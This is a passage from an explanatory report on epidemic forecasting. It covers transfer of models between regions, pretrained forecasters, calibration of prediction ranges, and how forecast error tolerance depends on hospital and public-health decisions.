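The transfer worked well for central forecasts. TiRex, a pretrained model that had seen no local data, was the best existing model and beat every network trained on the short local records. Adding the transferred correction cut its average error by 7%. In Malaysia, the local epidemic model on its own had an average error of 1,335 cases, compared with 24 for TiRex, because 78 weeks of data was too little to fit it. It was still useful as an input, since the corrected forecasts were 7.5% worse without it in Malaysia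 and 11.5% worse in Mexico.

Shukla and colleagues also tested how much of the correction should be local. Learning the whole correction from only local data raised the error by 5% in Malaysia and left it about the same in Mexico. Giving every state its own scale and offset, instead of one pair per country, changed the error by less than 1%, because there was too little data to fit state-level adjustments reliably.

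The ranges did less well. Shukla and colleagues used a conformal method that keeps replacing old errors with new ones. Their charts show four states where the 90% ranges contained nearly every later count, but overall coverage was about 87% in Mexico and 81% in Malaysia. By the formula above, 81% coverage means errors were about a quarter larger than those used to set the range. They attribute the shortfall to larger peaks in the test weeks than in the mostly quiet calibration weeks. Coverage was the same without the transferred correction, so the correction didn't cause the shortfall.

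The test is therefore good evidence that a central forecast can transfer between countries. It doesn't show that Colombia's range would work in Mexico, because the widths came from local errors, and even those widths were too narrow.

### Do models trained on many regions make local assumptions unnecessary?

Some researchers hope so. *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* proposes a single pretrained model of infectious disease that forecasters could adapt to a new setting with minimal data. *Chronos-2* (2026) presents a general-purpose pretrained model that made competitive short-term forecasts of respiratory illness in Europe from past counts alone. Forecasting several countries together improved its results.

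The evidence on central forecasts favours pretrained models. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 40 epidemic datasets from 27 places. Two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, had the lowest typical errors at every horizon, and no model trained on the local data matched them statistically. They were less dominant on small datasets with many zeros and on mosquito-borne diseases, where older methods sometimes did better.

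The competing models ran mostly at their default settings, so some of the gap may come from poor tuning. Panja and colleagues scored only central forecasts, so they did not test the ranges.

Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025), in *Mantis*, give the best case that a range built in one region holds in another, because they scored ranges. They trained a network on more than 400 million days of simulated outbreaks and no real data, then used it without local fitting. According to *Reservoir* (2026), which describes the simulated data, public health agencies in several countries now use the model.

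Mantis's 95% ranges contained 87 to 92% of outcomes across seven forecasting tasks covering six diseases and flu-like illness. The ranges from an LSTM network retrained on local data contained 70 to 80%. On early COVID-19 deaths in US states, Mantis had 91% coverage and the official ensemble of expert models had 90%. These are impressive results for a model trained without data from real epidemics, but the tests were retrospective, and a 95% range with 87% coverage misses more than twice as often as it should. Mantis also made some large individual errors, such as forecasting that the 2004 dengue surge in the Brazilian state of Alagoas would come 18 weeks earlier than it did.

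Mantis still contains assumptions about reporting, delays and recovery, which Dudley and colleagues built into its simulator. The simulator applies under-reporting and delays to each artificial outbreak and never uses an average infectious period longer than 10 days. The pretrained network therefore relies on a spread of assumptions instead of one region's, and that spread determines how wide its error ranges are. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) likewise argues that one fixed mechanism can't transfer across diseases and regions, and describes a model trained on a mixture of mechanisms.

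Suppose a network is trained on many regions whose reported cases were growing at 0.10 a day. In 80% of them, infections caused all the growth, and the count two weeks later was 811, give or take the propagated factor of 1.54. In the other 20%, an expansion in testing caused half the growth and then stopped, so the count was about 405, with the same factor. A network given only case counts can't distinguish the two kinds of region, so it has to give both the same 95% range, about 310 to 1,230.

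| Share of training regions where testing expanded | The network's 95% range | Coverage where testing was steady | Coverage where testing expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 310 to 1,230 | 97% | 87.5% |
| 2% | 480 to 1,250 | 96% | 22% |

Overall coverage is 95% in both rows, so a test that averages over regions would not reveal the problem. A forecaster who knew that the region's testing had expanded and stopped could publish a much narrower and correctly placed range of about 260 to 630. Training on many regions reduces the need to estimate local values from scratch, but it can't supply facts about a region that are missing from the counts.

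Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) found in *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* that neural networks trained on both real and simulated outbreaks forecast COVID-19 cases in US states better than networks trained on real data alone. Using genetic data on the virus to forecast each variant's cases separately improved accuracy further.

### Partial pooling

A forecaster in a new region still needs a range on the first day, and other regions are the main source for one. The usual mistake is to treat them as a single large region. Suppose ten comparable regions had growth rates averaging 0.15 a day, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between regions. The average is known to within 0.03/√10, or 0.0095, and using only that uncertainty multiplies and divides a two-week forecast by 1.3. But the new region is one more draw from the spread, so its uncertainty is

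$$\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.0095^2} = 0.031$$

and the factor is 2.4.

Partial pooling estimates each region's value together with the spread between regions, and uses the group's distribution as the prior for each region. As a region's own counts accumulate, they outweigh the prior. The estimate of the spread is the weak point. With ten regions, the true standard deviation between regions could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, and the regions with good records may not be typical.

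Some quantities are also awkward to share. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, add a single term to any forecasting model so that its forecasts slow down as people become immune. If the original forecast for day t is ŷ_t, the new one is

$$\tilde y_t = \hat y_t\, e^{-\theta \sum \hat y}$$

where the sum runs over the forecast counts. They learn θ separately in each region from past forecast errors. Error fell by 8 to 12.5% for COVID-19 admissions and 18 to 23% for flu, depending on the model, and most of the gain came around peaks. Nearly every region benefited.

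In their simulated example, however, θ stayed at zero until the first wave began to slow, so it doesn't help a region while its first wave is rising. Gibson and colleagues note that regions could share θ through partial pooling, but they didn't try it. Because θ multiplies raw counts, its value should be smaller in a region that has more people or reports more of its infections. Regions would have to share a version of θ adjusted for population and reporting rate.

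### Calibrating on whole regions

Holding out regions can also set the width of the range. A forecaster with data from many regions would:

1. leave one region out and train the model on the rest;
2. forecast the missing region and record the error;
3. repeat this for every region;
4. rank the errors, one per region, and use the conformal rule to choose the width.

When the range is calibrated on regions left out of training, its width reflects the size of the model's errors in new regions. The strict conformal guarantee requires that the final model never train on the calibration regions. Holding out each region in turn allows every region to be used for both training and calibration, but it weakens the guarantee slightly.

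The number of regions limits the coverage a forecaster can guarantee. A 95% range needs at least 19 regions. The ten US health regions in the flu study support a range of about 90% at most, and the largest of the ten errors would set its width. Adding more weeks from the same regions doesn't raise this limit, because those weeks still reflect the same regions' testing, population and politics. The regions must also be exchangeable with the new one, which is plausible for another American state but doubtful for another country.

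### Favouring similar regions

If some regions resemble the new one more than others, the forecaster can give more weight to the errors from those regions, but this quickly reduces the effective amount of data. Suppose 5 of 49 regions get a weight of 1 and the other 44 get 0.05. To allow for an error larger than any seen before, the new region also gets a weight of 1, which is 12% of the total weight. A 95% range can leave out only 5% of the weight, so the method returns an infinite range.

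Sen and Saha ran into this problem in a simulation where the calibration data lay far from the targets. The weighted method gave infinite ranges for a quarter of the targets, and the remaining 90% ranges contained the true value 88% of the time. When they held out whole states, weighting nearby monitors more heavily gave average coverage of 87%, no better than equal weights.

Choosing the weights is harder still for epidemics. Kalmar and Västmanland matched on recent cases. In China, a city's economic output, latitude and longitude explained only 22% of the variation in how fast transmission fell (on a log scale). Sun and colleagues used the same relationship to predict the factor by which the transmission rate is multiplied each day in two foreign capitals. The prediction for Seoul was almost exact, at 0.704 compared with a fitted value of 0.709. For Tokyo, the prediction was 0.631 and the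 fitted value was 0.687, a gap that compounds to understate the transmission rate by nearly half after a week.

### Widening first, then updating

A simpler remedy is to start with a wider range and narrow it as local errors come in. Widening the borrowed range by half on the log scale gives about 370 to 1,770 cases a day, which contains every outcome in the first table. The extra half is a judgement, but it doesn't seem excessive, since errors in Sen and Saha's hardest states were 1.38 times the usual size.

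The forecaster can then use local errors to decide whether to keep the range. They can also estimate the ratio v from these errors and multiply the range by it, but the estimate is rough at first. With 8 independent errors, its standard error is about 25%, and 8 non-overlapping two-week forecasts take 16 weeks. If those weeks are quiet, the estimate will be too low for the next wave, as happened with dengue.

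Updating the model itself brings smaller gains. Jafari and colleagues compared retraining PatchTST on all the data to date every 200, 100, 50 and 10 weeks. Retraining every 10 weeks instead of every 200 cut the average squared error by 4%. Retraining the model and adjusting the range based on past errors can respond to a change in testing only after it has caused forecast errors, so a forecaster who hears that the region is opening new test sites should widen the range that day.

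## How much forecast error can a decision bear?

Error tolerance is the largest forecast error that would leave a decision unchanged or do acceptably little harm. It depends on the decision rather than the model, so two people using the same forecast can have very different tolerances. Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, give the example of a forecast of light rain on a day when heavy rain falls. The error hardly matters to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but it could be catastrophic for an official deciding whether to issue a flood warning.

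### Why a rule such as "within 10%" fails

Suppose 2.5% of reported cases in the example region go to hospital on the day of the report, which matches the earlier assumption of 1 admission per 100 infections. The hospitals can take 25 new patients a day and will open an extra ward if they expect more. They reach that limit at 1,000 reported cases a day.

| Forecast of reported cases a day | Expected admissions a day | Error that would change the decision |
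|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.5 | Cases more than three times the forecast |
| 811 | 20 | Cases 23% above the forecast |
| 950 | 24 | Cases 5% above the forecast |
| 1,600 | 40 | Cases 38% below the forecast |

If cases turn out 10% above the forecast, the decision is wrong only in the third row. A rule that accepts any forecast within 10% would accept the forecast in that row but reject a forecast of 300 that was 50% too low, even though that error does no harm.

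### Does the range cross the bed limit?

The propagated 95% range of 525 to 1,250 reported cases a day corresponds to 13 to 31 admissions, which includes the limit of 25 admissions, or 1,000 cases. On the log scale, 1,000 cases is 0.21 above the central forecast of 811. The forecast's standard deviation on that scale is 0.222, so the chance of exceeding the limit is about 17%.

Whether a 17% chance of exceeding the limit justifies opening the ward depends on what the ward costs and how much harm it would prevent. If opening it costs C and being caught without it causes a loss of L, the average loss from waiting is pL, where p is the chance of exceeding the limit. The hospitals should open the ward when p is greater than C/L. With p at 17%, they should open it if it costs less than 17% of the loss it would prevent.

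The narrower range from the first section, 633 to 989, has the same centre but ends below the limit, and implies only about a 2% chance of exceeding it. A planner whose ward costs a tenth as much as the harm it would prevent would open it on the wider range but not on the narrower one. The limit also depends on the share of reported cases admitted to hospital. If that share were 3% instead of 2.5%, the limit would fall to 833 cases a day and the chance of exceeding it would rise to 45%. A forecaster who borrows the share from another region needs to include its uncertainty in the range.

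### How many beds to prepare

Often the decision is how much to prepare. Let each missing place cost c_short and each unused place cost c_surplus, and let F(x) be the forecast probability that x places will be enough. One more place saves c_short with probability 1 − F(x) and wastes c_surplus with probability F(x). It is worth adding places until the two balance:

$$F(x) = \frac{c_{\text{short}}}{c_{\text{short}} + c_{\text{surplus}}}$$

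The best stock level is therefore a percentile of the forecast, and the ratio of the two costs determines which one.

| Cost of a missing place, compared with an unused one | Percentile | Places to prepare for day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50th | 20 |
| 3 times | 75th | 24 |
| 9 times | 90th | 27 |
| 99 times | 99th | 34 |

If a missing place costs nine times as much as an unused one, preparing for the central forecast costs more than twice as much on average as preparing for the 90th percentile. If the forecaster's range were half as wide as it should be, the stated 90th percentile would be only 23 places. Hospitals that prepared for it would run short 26% of the time instead of 10%, and the average cost would rise by 27%. The weighted interval score (WIS) would worsen by only about 11%.

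*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula as 1 − C/L, where C is the price of a unit and L is the loss when a needed unit is missing. The two versions agree because an unused unit wastes C, while a missing one costs L − C after subtracting the price saved by not buying it.

The quantile loss for a 90th-percentile forecast is 0.9 for each case by which the observed count exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each case by which it is below it. This is proportional to the loss of a planner for whom planning for too few cases is nine times as bad as planning for too many. The WIS averages such losses over many percentiles, so it represents the average loss to many planners who weigh the two errors differently. The usual equal weights make the score approximate a standard statistical measure, but Gerding and colleagues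 point out that they have no public health rationale.

### How far ahead a forecast stays useful

On the log scale, the forecast error caused by a wrong growth rate increases in proportion to time, which is why Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, treat log-scale scores as a test of the forecast growth rate. The longest useful horizon is therefore the log-scale error a planner can tolerate divided by the likely error in the growth rate. In the worked region, the growth rate has a standard deviation of 0.01 a day, so its error could plausibly reach about 0.02 a day. A planner who can accept cases 1.5 times the forecast, or 0.405 on the log scale, could use forecasts up to about 21 days ahead if growth were the only source of error. Including drift in the reported fraction and the delay correction shortens this to 12 days.

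| Largest acceptable ratio between outcome and forecast | Longest horizon at which the 95% range stays within it |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2 days |
| 1.5 | 12 days |
| 2 | 28 days |

Halving the uncertainty in growth would raise the figure in the middle row to 18 days but hardly change the one in the first row, because the delay correction uses up most of the first row's tolerance on day one.

European COVID-19 forecasts from March 2021 to December 2022 also lost accuracy roughly in proportion to how far ahead they were made. For a central forecast of 1,000 cases, Bosse and colleagues' fitted equations give average log-scale scores of 0.27, 0.45, 0.63 and 0.76 at one to four weeks ahead, where higher scores are worse. For a central forecast of 100 deaths, the score only roughly doubles over the same period, from 0.21 to 0.45.

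Ecologists have a formal version of this calculation. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) defines the forecast limit as the first time the error exceeds a stated tolerance, and a relative limit as the point where the forecast stops beating a simple benchmark. The two limits can differ greatly, since a model may beat the benchmark for weeks after its errors have become too large for a hospital to plan around. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, a 2020 guideline, recommends that forecasters state their horizon and justify its length.

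Tolerance can also grow with the horizon, because a planner with more time can correct a larger mistake. For COVID-19 forecasts at 42 Maryland hospitals, Marshall and colleagues set the tolerance at the number of beds a hospital could add or remove before the date being forecast, based on its past changes. Their score divides the error by the tolerance and is capped at 1, because once an error is too large for the hospital to correct, a larger one does no further damage. Forecasts 14 days ahead generally scored better than those 2 days ahead, despite their wider ranges.

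The table shows how large a bed shortfall hospitals in the worked example's region can correct if they can add one bed per day of warning. The figures don't account for the falling number of susceptible people.

| Days ahead | Central forecast of admissions | Top of the 95% range | Gap | Places the hospitals can add in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 7 |
| 14 | 20 | 31 | 11 | 14 |
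| 21 | 41 | 72 | 31 | 21 |

After about 16 days, the gap exceeds the hospitals' capacity to respond. The forecast for tomorrow also fails, because the gap is 1.3 places and the hospitals can add only one.

Better data can't extend the forecast horizon indefinitely. Castro and Ares (2020), in *Predictability*, found that even with error-free artificial data, possible epidemic paths diverge very quickly after a short reliable period. But the limit depends on the quantity being forecast. According to *Prediction of invasion from the early stage of an epidemic* (2012), a simple SIR epidemic has no such horizon for quantities that depend only on transmissibility, such as its final size.

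Less accurate forecasts can still support decisions where errors do less harm. *Spatio-temporal machine learning for multi-horizon prediction of bluetongue outbreaks*, a study of a viral disease of livestock, recommends using forecasts five or six months ahead for preparation and resource planning, but not to trigger interventions directly.

### Scoring forecasts by the decisions they lead to

Gerding and colleagues scored two-week-ahead COVID-19 forecasts from the Omicron wave of 2021–22 by how well they would have guided the allocation of 15,000 units of a medical resource among American states. The best plan gives every state the same forecast probability of having enough. The allocation score is the unmet need that perfect foresight would have avoided, so lower is better.

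| Method | Allocation score | Average WIS |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble | 389 | 70 |
| Sharing by population, without a forecast | 464 | none |
| Hub's trained ensemble | 483 | 87 |
| Another team's ensemble of Hub models | 526 | 67 |
| Baseline, repeating the latest count | 594 | 93 |

Only the first ensemble, and none of the individual models, did better than sharing supplies by population. The forecast with the best WIS ranked fourth among the forecasts on allocation. The allocation score depends on which states need more than others. In one of Gerding and colleagues' examples, doubling the forecasts for both of two locations left the allocation unchanged. A testing change that affected every state equally might therefore do little damage, but the same change in one state would send supplies to the wrong place. The exercise was hypothetical and assumed that each admission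 needed one unit.

Other decisions depend on whether cases will pass an outbreak threshold. *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam* compared acting on forecasts with always acting and never acting, over a range of thresholds and cost ratios. The forecasts had value in 76% of provinces one month ahead and 65% four to six months ahead. They had no value in the north, where dengue is usually absent.

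*Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* (Campbell, Colón-González et al., 2026) assessed the system's live forecasts from July 2019 to September 2022. In four decision scenarios, 83 to 94% of outbreak warnings and all-clears were correct at the best probability cut-off. This measure gives a missed outbreak and a false alarm equal weight. Where outbreaks occur in 5% of months, a system that never issued a warning would be correct 95% of the time.

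Scoring a forecast at a single threshold can also miss errors far above it. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable language models forecast better when scored at the usual threshold, but worse when the score included the upper tail. It recommends testing several high thresholds or using a score that covers the whole distribution.

### Controlling an epidemic with late and incomplete data

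Allocation scores assume that the decision doesn't change how many people fall ill, which is reasonable for ventilators but not for lockdowns. *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* (Beregi and Parag, 2025) simulates a government that repeatedly forecasts an epidemic and chooses between no restrictions, social distancing and full lockdown. The government aims to keep infections near a target while limiting the cost of restrictions.

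The government received counts that were delayed by 10.5 days on average and included about 30% of infections (25% according to the figure captions). The table shows how far infections overshot the target.

| Simulated disease | Weekly policy review | Fortnightly policy review |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (R0 3.5, mean generation time 6.5 days) | About 5 times the target | About 10 times |
| Ebola (R0 2.5, mean generation time 15 days) | About 3 times | About 4 times |

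The difference comes largely from how fast the diseases spread. With these values, uncontrolled infections multiply about twelvefold in 10.5 days for COVID-19 but only double for Ebola. A health service that relies on delayed data to control a fast-spreading disease therefore needs a much larger margin above its target.

Reporting delays did more harm than under-reporting. When delays averaged 10.5 to 14 days or more, a fixed cycle of 45 days of lockdown and 9 days without it could limit infections better than the forecasting method, but at a higher cost and only because Beregi and Parag had tuned the cycle to the disease. The forecasting method did better when delays varied widely, because some reports then arrived early.

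These overshoots are probably larger than a well-run agency would face, because the simulated government made no correction for delay or under-reporting. But in most of the simulations, it knew exactly how well each restriction worked.

### CDC's outlook for the 2025–26 season

In August 2025, CDC forecast that the winter's combined peak in hospital admissions for COVID-19, flu and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) would probably be within 20% of the previous season's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* compares the forecast with what happened.

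| | Peak weekly admissions per 100,000, 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three diseases | 19.5 | 16.6 | −15% |
| COVID-19 | 4.2 | 2.0 | −52% |
| RSV | 3.9 | 3.0 | −23% |

The combined forecast was right, and a hospital that prepared for the previous year's peak would have had some spare capacity. The COVID-19 forecast wrongly predicted a peak similar to or higher than the last one, and the December update repeated the error weeks before the peak. CDC rounds the fall in RSV to "approximately 20%" and counts it as consistent with the outlook, although the fall was slightly outside the range.

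The large error for COVID-19 did little harm to planning for total beds, which depends mostly on the combined figure. But anyone ordering COVID-19 treatments from the same outlook could have bought about twice as many as the peak required. The 20% margin is also not based on any hospital's capacity. CDC would have counted a combined peak of 23 per 100,000 as a success, but a hospital with room for only 21 would have run out of beds. *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (2026), which forecasts combined admissions for the same three diseases, proposes linking such forecasts to bed demand and staffing triggers in future work.

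### When nobody states the costs

Decision makers rarely say how much worse a shortage is than a surplus. Gerding and colleagues accept that some users, such as officials keeping the public informed, may be unable to put a number on the loss. Their score also leaves out fairness between places. *A proactive/reactive mass screening approach with uncertain symptomatic cases* uses the same cost ratio to weigh missed infections against false alarms, and notes that there is no agreed way to value either. It values a missed infection at the cost of hospital treatment, which ranged from $31,339 to $111,213 for COVID-19.

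A rough cost ratio is often enough. If a missing place costs somewhere in that range and an unused one costs $5,000, the best percentile is between the 86th and the 96th. In the worked region, that means preparing 26 to 30 places, even though the cost of a missing place varies more than threefold.

Forecasters who publish several percentiles, as teams in CDC's flu challenge do with 23, also don't need to know each user's costs. A hospital manager can plan around the 95th percentile while a clinic with little to lose uses the median. Percentiles for single days are not enough to forecast the number of occupied beds, which depends on admissions over many days. Adding up the 95th percentile for each day overstates the 95th percentile of the total unless the daily errors move together perfectly. Planners who need totals should ask for simulated epidemic paths instead.

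The published percentiles must also be accurate in the tails. In the 2022–23 flu season, the 95% ranges from CDC's national ensemble contained only about 81% of outcomes. If the misses were split evenly between high and low, admissions exceeded the 97.5th percentile nearly 10% of the time. A hospital that considered a shortage 39 times as bad as a surplus would have planned for that percentile, but that level of preparation was right for a ratio of only about nine.
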